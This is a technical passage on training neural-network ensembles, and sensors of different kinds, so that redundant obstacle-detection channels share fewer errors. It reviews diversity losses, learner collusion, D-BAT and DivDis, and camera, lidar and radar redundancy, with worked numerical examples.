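Stochastic multiple choice learning instead updates only the network with the smallest loss on each input. This is close to minimising the joint error rate, since only one channel has to be right, but it allows a useless solution in which one obstacle detector always reports an obstacle and the other always reports a clear track. One of them is then right on every image. In Buschjäger and colleagues' test, an ensemble of sixteen one-bit networks trained this way had an accuracy of roughly 5%, worse than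 a single network. They do not report how often at least one of the sixteen was right.

### Penalising the same wrong answer

The loss that Gottschalk and colleagues used to lower the correlation between letter-reading networks acts on errors directly. For two networks A and B, the penalty is

−average over training images of [1(A wrong) × ln(1 − p_B(A's answer)) + 1(B wrong) × ln(1 − p_A(B's answer))].

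Here 1(A wrong) is A's error indicator, and p_B(A's answer) is the probability that B gives to the class A chose. If A misreads a Q as an O and B gives O a probability of 0.6, the penalty for this image is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If B gives O only 0.1, it is 0.11. Training adds the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual cross-entropy. (This λ is not a blending factor as in NCL and can be far larger than 1.)

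Network B can reduce the penalty equally well by moving probability from O to the right letter or to another wrong letter, such as G. Only the ordinary cross-entropy favours the right letter. The penalty therefore discourages the networks from giving the same wrong answer, which is weaker than discouraging them from both being wrong on the same input.

With only two classes, any probability that B does not give to A's wrong answer goes to the right one, so the penalty becomes ordinary cross-entropy on the images that A gets wrong. For an obstacle detector, the method therefore just gives the images that one channel gets wrong extra weight in the other channel's training. At λ = 7.5, an image that only A gets wrong counts 8.5 times as much in B's training as an image that both get right.

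Gottschalk and colleagues first trained pairs of networks on the EMNIST letters with penalty weights (λ) from 0 to 200. At λ = 7.5, the error correlation fell to about 0.5, the networks' average accuracy dropped slightly, and their joint accuracy rose by almost one point from 93.5%. The paper describes joint accuracy as the accuracy of the pooled answer, obtained by adding the two networks' probabilities, but also defines it as the share of letters that at least one network reads correctly. The 93.5% fits the second definition, because two ordinarily trained networks both misread about 6.5% of the letters by the earlier estimate, while pooling two ordinary networks in the five-network experiment gives an accuracy of only 92%. If the second definition is right, the penalty cut the share of letters that both networks misread from about 6.5% to 5.6%, removing about one shared error in seven.

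Stronger penalties were harmful. At λ = 200, average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%, yet the correlation was still just below 0.3 and statistical tests rejected independence. If the two networks were equally accurate, they would both be wrong at once on about 14% of the letters, more than twice the rate without a penalty.

Even with the best weight, the networks still shared most of their confident errors. On the eighth of the EMNIST letters where the networks were least certain, λ = 7.5 lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.07, but in the three groups where they were most certain, it stayed between 0.99 and 1.0. The effect was more even on the CIFAR10 photographs, where the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21 in the least certain group and from 1.0 to 0.89 in the most certain. The networks learned to differ mainly on inputs that a confidence threshold could already have flagged.

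For five networks, Gottschalk and colleagues add up the penalties of all ten pairs and scale the sum. The table gives the share of test letters that enough of the networks read correctly.

| λ | Mean correlation | At least 1 of 5 right | At least 3 of 5 right | All 5 right | Pooled answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
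| 10 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

At λ = 10, a system that needs only one correct channel gained one percentage point, but one that needs three lost two, so the value of the penalty depends on the k-out-of-n rule. Individual accuracies fell from 92% to between 85% and 91%. At λ = 100, the errors of the four networks that became inaccurate were more strongly correlated with each other than with those of the network that stayed accurate.

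Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation of the errors directly. This brought the correlation below zero but improved the k-out-of-n results even less than the other penalty did. Losses that forced the networks' output probabilities to be independent or opposed made training uncontrollable. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the penalty brought no further gain, and the share of digits that at least one network read correctly fell from 0.97 without it to 0.96 at λ = 10 and 0.88 at λ = 100.

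### Too few training errors to learn from

All these losses are computed on the training images, where modern networks make few mistakes, and developers often train until the loss there is close to zero. Buschjäger and colleagues point out that, by their decomposition, if every member's loss is zero, the spread must be zero too, because the ensemble's loss cannot be negative. Both terms of generalised NCL are then zero, and training has nothing left to correct, whatever the value of λ.

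The same problem is easier to see in the shared-error penalty, because its indicators are zero wherever both networks are right. If two networks each misread 0.1% of 60,000 training images and 1% of new ones, the penalty acts on only about 60 images per network. From these, the networks would have to learn to fail differently on a much wider range of inputs. The small networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments probably made more training errors, which may be why the penalty had some effect.

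The few errors that remain on the training images are also a poor sample of future errors, because many of them may come from wrong labels. If an annotator has labelled a Q as an O and network A correctly answers Q, the loss counts A as wrong and penalises network B for giving any probability to Q, which pushes B away from the right answer. A developer could compute the penalty on images held out from training, but this leaves fewer images for ordinary training, and the networks will begin to fit the held-out images too once the penalty uses them.

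Other penalties do not depend on errors. Some reward disagreement on unlabelled images, while Yunis penalises similarity inside the networks. He trained ImageNet classifiers one after another, increasing the loss of each new one when its middle layers arranged a batch of images in the same way as those of an earlier network. He then trained a simple classifier on the combined features of the finished networks to classify CIFAR-100 photographs. It was right on 35.7% of them, against 29.8% when the networks differed only by chance. The combined features evidently held more information, but a single classifier that reads them all is a different system from several channels that must each give an answer. The same penalty brought no improvement in language models.

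## What diversity losses do to large networks

Buschjäger and colleagues found that strongly encouraging diversity worked well for the smallest networks but harmed the larger ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this pattern on a much larger scale in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles, nearly all with four members of the same architecture, on four photo datasets and found that diversity losses usually help small networks and harm large ones.

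### Pushing networks apart and pulling them together

Each ensemble trained on the usual loss plus a term for how much the members' predictions differ. As a reward, the term pushes the members apart, and as a penalty it pulls them together. Abe and colleagues used four measures of difference:

- the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the right class
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, between each member's prediction and the average of the others
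- the same divergence computed across all the members at once
- the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss (rewarding this difference is the same as generalised NCL)

The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which is few by current standards but enough for a network to classify most images correctly and with high confidence. A trial counted as better or worse than an ordinary ensemble, whose members are trained separately, only if their accuracies differed by more than two standard errors.

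| Networks | Training | Trials | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Pushed apart | 85 | 66 | 7 | 12 |
| Large | Pushed apart | 134 | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Small | Pulled together | 82 | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Large | Pulled together | 155 | 37 | 78 | 40 |

(The paper's separate counts for each measure add up to slightly different totals.)

Rewarding variance showed the largest difference between small and large networks. It helped in all 20 trials with small networks, but it hurt in 25 of 35 trials with large networks and helped in only 5. No diversity measure helped large networks in more than about a fifth of trials.

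Training large networks to make more similar predictions did no harm in about three quarters of the trials. Abe and colleagues suggest that this has a similar effect to using a larger network, whose predictions vary less between training runs, but they did not test the idea.

Many trials repeat the same network with a different weight on the diversity term. A developer would keep only the best weight, so the counts understate what a carefully tuned loss can do. But on ImageNet, neither of the two weights tested helped. Three separately trained ResNet-18 networks had a merged accuracy of 71.5%, while generalised NCL gave 71.1% at λ = 0.5 and 70.2% at λ = 0.9. There were no repeat runs to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

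Diversity losses shift gradually from helping to hurting as networks grow. Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of fully connected networks of four sizes on Covertype, a table of numerical data. Ensembles of the smallest networks, with two layers of 32 units, improved whenever a diversity loss was used, while ensembles of the largest, with eight layers of 1,024 units, always got worse. For networks half as wide as the largest, a weak diversity loss helped and a strong one hurt.

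### Why confident networks lose accuracy

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already confident and right. If two classifiers both give the right class a probability of 0.5, they can move to 0.8 and 0.2 without changing their average. If both give it 0.99, neither can go above 1, so they can differ much only if one drops. Probabilities of 1 and 0.79 average 0.895, which raises the ensemble's cross-entropy loss from 0.010 to 0.111. A stronger push for diversity would make one of the two classifiers wrong.

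Confident, correct predictions are common in large networks. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks was more than 90% confident on about 55% of the ImageNet validation images, and right on about 95% of those.

A diversity loss could avoid the problem by separating the networks only on images they would otherwise get wrong, but training cannot identify those images in advance. Abe and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 test images on which the diversity loss had spread the members' predictions most, and found that an ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. The same was true of small networks, but small networks make more unsure or wrong predictions, and pushing the members apart can improve these.

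If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when outputs have no upper limit. Abe and colleagues trained large image networks on squared error instead of cross-entropy, and encouraging diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. In a second test, label smoothing, which trains networks to be less certain, reduced the harm but did not remove the trend.

### Learner collusion

Unbounded outputs can spread apart without improving the ensemble. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied the generalised NCL objective between separate training (λ = 0) and joint training (λ = 1). Joint training minimises the loss of the average, which is what a test of the ensemble measures, but on ImageNet it was worse than separate training for all eight architectures tested, by 4 to 14 percentage points. An ensemble of five ResNet-18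 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

Suppose the true distance to an obstacle is 1 and two identical members both output 0.9. If one output rises by c and the other falls by c, the average stays at 0.9, but the measured diversity, which is the mean squared distance from the average, rises from 0 to c². With c = 0.5, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, and the diversity is 0.25. The members' mean squared error rises by the same amount, from 0.01 to 0.26, while the ensemble's squared error stays at 0.01.

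Jeffares and colleagues call this effect learner collusion. At λ = 1 the loss is the same for every value of c, so training does not push the offsets towards zero. Training the members separately does penalise them, because each member's own error is smallest when c is close to zero.

The effect sets in abruptly near λ = 1. For squared error, Jeffares and colleagues prove that training with weight λ is equivalent to training each member separately towards a shifted target. The shift is α times the ensemble's error, where α = 1/√(1 − λ) − 1, in the direction that corrects the error. If the true value is 1 and the ensemble outputs 0.9, each member trains towards 1.1 at λ = 0.75 and towards 1.9 at λ = 0.99. Above λ = 1 the objective has no minimum even for cross-entropy, because one member's probability for the right class can approach zero while the others keep the ensemble's loss finite.

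They looked for three signs of collusion in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tables of numerical data:

- **Excessive spread.** On test data, the members' spread stayed low for most values of λ, then rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
- **Constant offsets.** Subtracting each member's average distance from the ensemble output, which leaves the ensemble's average error unchanged, removed about half of the spread at λ = 1. The other half could be offsets that vary with the input, or real differences between the members.
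- **Dependence on the other members.** Dropping 20 to 60% of the members at random increased the error sharply near λ = 1 and had little effect elsewhere.

The dropping test matters most for redundancy, because a jointly trained member whose offset another member cancels is not a channel.

Collusion can also affect classifiers, particularly when the ensemble averages raw class scores, which have no upper limit. Suppose two identical obstacle detectors each score "obstacle" 2 points above "clear" on an image, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Adding 3 to one detector's margin and subtracting 3 from the other's leaves the average unchanged, but their individual probabilities become 0.99 and 0.27, so the second detector misses the obstacle. If the offsets are the same on every image, the pair is equivalent to one detector with two alarm thresholds. A train that brakes on either alarm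 would then behave exactly as if it had only the more sensitive detector.

Jeffares and colleagues did not find a working remedy. They tried leaving a random share of the members out of each training step, so that no member's offset would always be cancelled by the same partner. This reduced the spread, but each member learned from fewer images, as in bagging, and the members' lower accuracy cancelled the benefit. They favour training the members separately and suggest intermediate values of λ as a possible direction for research. In their tests of small convolutional networks, an intermediate λ gave the lowest test loss, which fits the results of Abe and colleagues for small networks.

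### Language models trained one after another

The image classifiers in these studies can fit nearly all their training data, but language models cannot because the next word is often uncertain. Confident, correct predictions should therefore be less of an obstacle to diversity in language models. Yunis still found no significant gain from NCL over ordinary ensembles, and penalising similarity inside the networks did not help either.

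As with his image classifiers, he trained small transformer models one after another and penalised each new one for inner similarity to an earlier one. He trained them on a collection of simple stories and measured cross-entropy loss on Simple English Wikipedia. Ordinary ensembles had a loss of 7.68, and ensembles trained with five versions of the penalty had losses between 7.69 and 7.72. Giving extra weight to certain words in training, such as those the models predicted wrongly, made no significant difference either.

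Yunis found that the models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions. Their internal representations became less alike, but their gradients on the prediction task, which show how each example would change the model, stayed as similar as in ordinary ensembles. As with learner collusion, measured diversity rose without any increase in useful diversity.

This is weak evidence about better language models, because all of these models predicted the Wikipedia text badly. A loss of 7.68 means that they were about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 2,000 equally likely words.

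Training networks one after another did work in a deliberately simple case. Each image paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class (0 with a car, 1 with a truck). Networks trained in the usual way use only the digit. After training a small network, Yunis recorded the main directions in its weights and prevented the next network from using them. After many rounds, the networks came to rely on the photograph. Swapping the cars and trucks had almost no effect on the early networks' error, but it raised the later networks' error above 60%. The later networks also made more errors on unaltered images.

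Two channels built this way would use different evidence, which is what a redundant system needs. But the method did not carry over to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-100 test that Yunis also used for the similarity penalty, the ensemble scored 30.4%, barely above the 29.8% of an ordinary ensemble. He suspects that the large networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

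### Later claims of gains at scale

Later work has mostly accepted that training large networks to differ is risky. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that chance differences are often enough, and calls the benefit of explicit diversity losses for large models debated. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that, in tests on image-generating diffusion models, more varied predictions alone were not enough to improve an ensemble, although merging helped more when the members were weak or specialised.

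*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) makes the opposite claim for implicit ensembles, whose members share most of their weights. Its method adds a setting for how much the members differ. The paper accepts that forcing large members apart does harm, but reports results competitive with separately trained networks, and better ones as capacity grows, with far fewer weights.

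The two findings may be compatible. Members that share weights probably start out too similar, so some extra diversity can help them, whereas separately trained networks already differ by chance. The gain is of little use in a redundant system, because members that share weights are not separate channels.

### From the averaged answer to the joint error rate

Nearly all of these studies score the averaged answer, which can get worse while the joint error rate improves. This happened with Gottschalk and colleagues' five letter-reading networks at a penalty weight of 10. The average is usually wrong when every network is wrong, so its error rate is roughly an upper limit on the joint error rate. The drop from 71.5% to 70.2% on ImageNet therefore does not show whether the three networks shared more errors or fewer.

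The harm that Abe and colleagues describe is also milder for some redundant systems than for an ensemble that averages its networks' outputs. If one of two obstacle detectors loses confidence on an easy image, or even misses the obstacle, the train still brakes if the other detects it. A majority vote among three detectors is less fault-tolerant, because two such lapses on the same image make it fail. In both systems, a diversity loss that acts mostly on images the networks already get right has little effect on the errors they share.

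The advice to prefer better members applies more directly. Abe and colleagues also formed over 1,000 ensembles from networks trained separately, with no diversity loss. When members were equally good, mixing architectures gave slightly better results than using one. But the best ensembles overall had the most accurate members, even though those members made nearly identical predictions.

In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, MPL alone also misclassifies fewer images (9.8%) than a ResNet-50 and ALIGN both get wrong (11.1% at best), so replacing the ResNet-50 with a better network removes more errors than pairing it with a very different one. Keeping the ResNet-50 as a second channel beside MPL removes a few more.

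## Training channels to disagree on unlabelled data

The diversity losses described so far act on labelled images, and they harm large networks mainly because these networks already classify most of those images correctly. Other methods keep the networks accurate on the labelled images and make them differ elsewhere, either on unlabelled images or in the features they rely on. Researchers developed these methods to find one network that keeps working when conditions change, and usually keep the best member and discard the rest, so the methods' value for a redundant system is less obvious than it first looks.

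### Several rules that fit the same images

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both classify every training image correctly. The rules disagree on a cow in the desert, and nothing in the training data favours either of them. Researchers call such data underspecified. The problem also occurs in medicine. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a thin drain inserted as treatment, and a network can learn to rely on the drain. It then does worse on patients who have not yet been treated, the ones for whom the diagnosis matters.

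Neural networks tend to pick the simplest rule that fits, which is called simplicity bias. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, demonstrated it with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any one of the four was enough to identify the class. In each of four tests, only one picture matched the class and the other three were random. The best of 32 networks with different starting weights classified 99.7% of the images correctly when the digit was the informative picture, but none did better than about 51% on the other three tests, where guessing gives 50%. The same design could learn the other pictures when each was the only informative one in training, reaching 90% on house numbers, 77% on clothing and 69% on photographs.

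A second channel trained in the ordinary way will almost certainly learn the digit too, so both channels will be wrong on every image where the digit is misleading. The difficulty function is close to 1 on those images. A test set from the same source as the training images does not reveal the problem, because the digit is never misleading there.

### Penalising agreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a method called D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. Channel A trains normally. Channel B then trains on the same labelled images, with an extra penalty for each unlabelled image. For two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty is

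−ln[p_A(0) × p_B(1) + p_A(1) × p_B(0)],

where p_A(0) is the probability that A gives to class 0. The expression in brackets is the chance that the channels would disagree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

Suppose A has learned to classify images by their background, and an unlabelled image shows a cow on sand. A gives "camel" a probability of 0.9. If B gives it 0.8, the chance of disagreement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 and the penalty is 1.35. If B gives "camel" only 0.1, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Training therefore pushes B towards "cow". B must still correctly classify the labelled images of cows on grass and camels on sand. Of the two rules, only classifying by the animal fits those labels and also predicts "cow" for the cow on sand. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that B will learn this rule in a simplified case with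 two features.

The penalty does not depend on "cow" being the right answer, so if A had learned to recognise the animal, the same penalty would have pushed B towards the background.

The penalty's weight, α, ranged from 1 down to one millionth in the experiments. Large networks needed the smaller values because they can more easily find ways to disagree on the unlabelled images without learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues train the channels one after the other because training them together was unstable and could lose the simplest rule, which may be the right one. With more than two classes, they treat one channel's top answer as one class and merge all the others into a second.

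### Making the answers independent

Lee and colleagues argue against rewarding disagreement as such. A network that reverses every answer of another disagrees with it completely but uses the same features. Their method, DivDis, aims for answers that are statistically independent, and its penalty is the mutual information between them:

sum over all pairs of answers (a, b) of p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))].

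Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which one member predicts a and the other predicts b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each member alone. If both members predict "cow" for half the images, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, when they always agree or always disagree, and zero when they agree on exactly half the images. An optional term keeps each member's mix of predictions close to an expected one, usually the mix in the training labels, to stop a member from labelling every image a cow.

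The members are separate final layers, or heads, on one shared network. After training, someone labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In a test with images that combine a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to choose the head.

### Pushing the features apart

Teney and colleagues use only labelled images. For each image, they compute the gradient of each member's top score with respect to its input features, which shows which features would change the score. For each pair of members, they add λ times the dot product of the two gradients to the usual loss. If both members respond only to the digit, their gradients might both be (1, 0), with a dot product of 1. If one responds only to the digit and the other only to the photograph, the gradients might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with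 a dot product of 0. Both members still classify the training images correctly, but their answers differ more as inputs become less like those images.

In the collage test, 32 members were trained this way, and each of the four pictures was used by some of them. The best reached 82% on house numbers, 69% on clothing and 61% on photographs.

Two rival groups had less success with the method. Pagliardini and colleagues tried it with two members on a simpler collage and found that it either sacrificed accuracy or barely used the second feature. They point out that two networks can encode the same information and still have orthogonal gradients. Lee and colleagues found that their own implementation learned only the digit when they doubled the width and height of the collages. Neither test shows the method at its best, since Teney and colleagues recommend large sets of members (more than 64 seemed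 to help), though few redundant systems could run that many channels.

### Gains on data with a misleading feature

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the three methods, it is the accuracy of the best member.

| Test | Method | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the class only in training | D-BAT | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digit beside a coat or dress, digit misleading | D-BAT | 52.9 | 94.8 |
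| Digit beside a car or truck, digit misleading | D-BAT | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Birds, background always matches in training (worst group) | DivDis | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| Birds, background matches in 95% of training images | D-BAT | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | D-BAT | 80.3 | 93.1 |
| Household and office objects in a new visual style | D-BAT | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Human activities in unfamiliar places | Teney and colleagues | 64.9 | 67.1 |

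(The "worst group" is the least accurately classified of the four combinations of bird and background. The last row compares the best of 64 members with and without the penalty.)

The gains are very large where the researchers built in one feature that predicts the class perfectly in training and fails in the test. By comparison, training two networks normally and using labels to choose the better one gave a worst-group accuracy of only 36.0% on the birds. Where the misleading feature is weaker or less clear-cut, the gains are mostly a few points or less. On the X-rays of untreated patients, DivDis only raised the chance that the network scored a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737.

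The tumour images are the encouraging exception, since nobody had planted a misleading feature in them. D-BAT reached 93.1% using unlabelled images from the test hospital, and still reached 88.8% using unlabelled images from a different hospital. However, Pagliardini and colleagues tuned the method on labelled images from a hospital outside the training set, and a developer might not have such images.

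### How much depends on the unlabelled images

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) tests when D-BAT and DivDis work. It describes a set of unlabelled images by its spurious ratio, the share on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. At a ratio of 0, every unlabelled cow stands on sand. At 0.5, the background carries no information about the animal, and at 1 it always matches the animal, as in the training set.

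The best method depends on the share of unlabelled images on which the right rule and the misleading one agree. D-BAT works best when this ratio is 0, so that the rules disagree on every image. DivDis works best at 0.5, where the rules are independent. Away from its best ratio, each method lost up to 30 percentage points on the images of digits and vehicles, and neither changing the penalty weight nor adding members recovered the loss. This dependence on the ratio also explains why mutual information, which DivDis uses, selected the wrong rule in a toy problem by Pagliardini and colleagues, who invented D-BAT. All the unlabelled points in that problem contradicted the misleading rule, so the ratio was 0.

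A developer has to label a sample of the images to measure the spurious ratio. For a railway, the natural source of unlabelled images is footage from ordinary runs, and most of it probably shows the same combinations of scenery and objects as the training set. The ratio would then be close to 1, where both methods do no better than chance. The developer would have to look for unusual footage, and would need some idea of the misleading feature to know what counts as unusual.

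If the unlabelled footage comes from a different camera, channel B can learn to tell the two cameras apart, keep A's rule for the labelled footage and reverse it for the unlabelled footage. This satisfies the penalty without B learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails in this way when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than using different features.

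The architecture and pre-training matter just as much. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods on several combinations and found that the second-best was 10 to 20 points behind the best. No combination was best on both of their datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of which would do well. On the birds with a perfectly misleading background, the second-best combination for DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, no better than guessing. Even these figures assume that the developer always picks the better member.

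The best architecture depends on the unlabelled images. In one experiment, D-BAT reached 89% with a simple fully connected network and 57% with a ResNet-18. With the same training set but different unlabelled images, the fully connected network reached 55% and the ResNet-18 reached 77%.

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training more than two members, and they prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose there are two classes and four unlabelled images. One network is wrong on all four, and six others are each right on a different pair of images. Any two of these seven networks agree on at most half the images, so the set is as diverse as the penalty can make it, yet none of them does better than guessing. The methods work in practice because real networks learn some rules more readily than others, and the right rule is sometimes the next easiest to learn.

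### Two disagreeing channels on a train

On a task with two answers, channels that disagree cannot both be wrong, so if B disagrees with A on every image, the joint error rate is zero. But B is then wrong whenever A is right, so if A is right on 96% of the unlabelled images, B is wrong on 96% of them. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty causes a milder form of this effect, making B wrong on images that A classifies well.

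If two obstacle-detection channels disagree on every scene of the unlabelled kind, and the train brakes when either reports an obstacle, the train stops at every such scene. The pair in effect detects unfamiliar scenes, which is safe, and useful if such scenes are rare. When there are more than two possible answers, disagreement does not guarantee that one channel is right, because both can misread a sign in different ways.

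The images of digits and vehicles allow a rough estimate of the gain when the networks do not disagree completely. Two ordinary networks both rely on the digit, and when the digit is random they are both wrong on about 50% of images. In a D-BAT pair, one network is wrong on 50% and the other on about 27%. If the second relies only on the vehicle, their errors are independent and the joint error rate is about 13%. By this estimate, the method removes nearly three quarters of the shared errors, far more than a new random seed or a different architecture did on ImageNet. However, the channels conflict on half of these images, so the system needs a way to choose between them. Choosing one member in advance, as the original methods do, avoids the conflicts but leaves a single channel.

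When channels disagree, averaging their outputs can at least lower the system's confidence. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of photographs and tested them on photographs from a different dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7 but were 0.8 points less accurate on the classes used in training.

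Of the three methods, only D-BAT always produces separate networks. DivDis members share every layer except the last. Teney and colleagues used separate networks in the collage test but a shared feature extractor in the tests on photographs, where a fault in the shared part would affect every member. In D-BAT, B's training needs nothing from A except its answers on the unlabelled images, so two teams could use the method by exchanging only a file of probabilities.

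D-BAT and DivDis, however, are designed to find a set of models with one good member, whereas each redundant channel has to do the task without help from the others. If two channels were right on every unlabelled image, they would always agree, and both methods' penalties would be at their highest.

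## Different sensors: camera, lidar and radar channels

All the methods so far give both channels the same kind of input. If a person in dark clothes leaves no trace in a night-time image, no network can find them from that image, however it was trained. A channel with a different sensor might find them, because it uses a different physical signal. How much this helps depends on how many objects are hard to detect with either sensor.

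### What each sensor measures

A camera records light from the scene. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to thousands of points, together called a point cloud. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast an object approaches or recedes. The table draws on the account of driving sensors by Fernandez and Stiller in *Roadmap on Signal Processing for Next Generation Measurement Systems* (2021) and on *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026).

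| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Visible light, 380–780 nm | Its own laser pulses, about 905 nm | Its own radio waves, 76–81 GHz |
| Measures | Brightness and colour in each direction | Distance to single points and how strongly each reflects | Distance, and speed along the line of sight |
| Darkness and glare | Both hide objects | Works in the dark, but a low sun can blind it | Almost no effect |
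| Fog, rain and spray | Contrast drops, and water on the lens hides parts of the image | Droplets scatter the pulses, so range and number of points fall | Little effect, though water or dirt on the cover weakens the signal |
| Difficult surfaces | Objects that look like their background, glass | Dark surfaces that absorb the pulse, glass | Metal and walls that cause clutter and false echoes |
| Precision | Fine detail, but distance only by inference | Accurate distance, but few points on far objects | Direction about ten times less accurate than the other two |

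Fog interferes with both cameras and lidar. Lidar's wavelength lies just beyond visible red, and fog droplets, roughly ten micrometres across, are large enough to scatter both visible and lidar light. A radar wave is about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a droplet, and passes through fog almost undisturbed. In bad weather, radar failures should therefore be more independent of camera failures than lidar failures are.

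Radar is weak at measuring direction. An error of 1° misplaces an object 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, which is enough to make a person standing beside the track appear to be on the rails. An error of 0.1° shifts the object by only 17 centimetres. A radar channel that has to find obstacles by itself may therefore trigger braking for many things that are not in the way, especially on a railway, where the metal in rails, masts and bridges reflects the signal.

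### One fused network or one network per sensor

A developer can feed data from several sensors into one network. Many of these fusion detectors convert the camera images and the lidar points into two grids of features as if seen from above, then merge the grids and detect objects from the result. Training determines how much each sensor influences the output. Alternatively, each sensor can have its own complete network, with a separate rule that combines the networks' outputs.

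Only the second design gives separate channels. A fused network takes two inputs but produces one answer, so no second answer can cover for a wrong one. It may also fail when one sensor is missing. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that when all lidar points were missing, the fusion detectors of the time detected nothing, although the objects were still visible in the images. Training had made lidar the main source and the camera an aid. Later designs adjust how much weight each sensor gets to suit the situation, but they still give a single answer. *Redundant Perception and State Estimation for Reliable Autonomous Racing* (2018) makes the same distinction for a driverless race car, noting that fusing sensors improves accuracy but provides no redundancy if a sensor fails. On that car, lidar and cameras each estimate the position and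 colour of the track markers independently.

How sensors are connected to networks also affects testing. Gottschalk and colleagues list six ways to connect them, and point out that a developer can test a single fused network only as a whole. With one network per sensor, the developer can test each channel separately and measure how much their errors overlap. Several fused networks side by side are an intermediate case. They can compensate for each other's training errors, but a blinded camera affects all of them.

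Fusion has an advantage, though, because it can combine weak evidence. Suppose the chance that a person is at a certain spot is 1%, and the camera data alone or the lidar data alone would raise it to 20%. If each channel raises an alarm only above 50%, neither does. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the chance to about 86%. A fused network could then raise the alarm, but a voter that receives only a yes or no from each channel could not.

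Accuracy figures fit this argument. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors by mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A camera detector scored 55.0%, a lidar detector 65.5%, and their combined final outputs 66.7%. Four fusion detectors scored between 67.3% and 72.1%. The score doesn't show which system misses the fewest obstacles, because a fusion detector can raise its score by producing fewer false alarms.

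### Five views of one digit

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors with 3D-MNIST, which has 10,000 training and 2,000 test digits, each made of points in a small three-dimensional grid. They rotated the digits about one axis by five different angles, flattened each version into an image, and trained each of five networks on one of the five views. For comparison, the table includes their five letter-reading networks, which all received the same images. They trained the networks in both groups separately and averaged the results over 30 runs.

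| | Letters, same image for all | 3D digits, five views |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of the single networks | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| At least 1 of 5 right | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| At least 3 of 5 right | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| All 5 right | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The five views made up for much weaker networks. The letter networks were each wrong on 9% of inputs and all wrong at once on 4%, so redundancy roughly halved the error rate. The digit networks were each wrong on about 25% and all wrong at once on 3%, an eightfold reduction, though independent errors would have left only about 0.1%. Adding the loss that penalises shared errors brought no further gain.

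The comparison varies both the dataset (letters or digits) and the views. A cleaner test would be to give five networks the same view of the digits. But the higher error rate is unlikely to explain the low correlation, since two networks that each misclassified about 28% of the CIFAR10 photographs had a correlation of about 0.73.

Two views of one object are weaker evidence than two physical sensors, because the views differ from real sensors in ways that could make shared failures either more or less common. The views come from the same points, and rotation about one axis leaves each point's position along that axis unchanged, so all five images share the digit's layout in one direction, and a badly written digit is badly written in all of them. Physical sensors differ more. For example, a dark coat that returns few laser pulses may stand out clearly against snow in a camera image. But the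 experiment has no fog, dirt or sunlight, which can disturb several sensors at once. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar.

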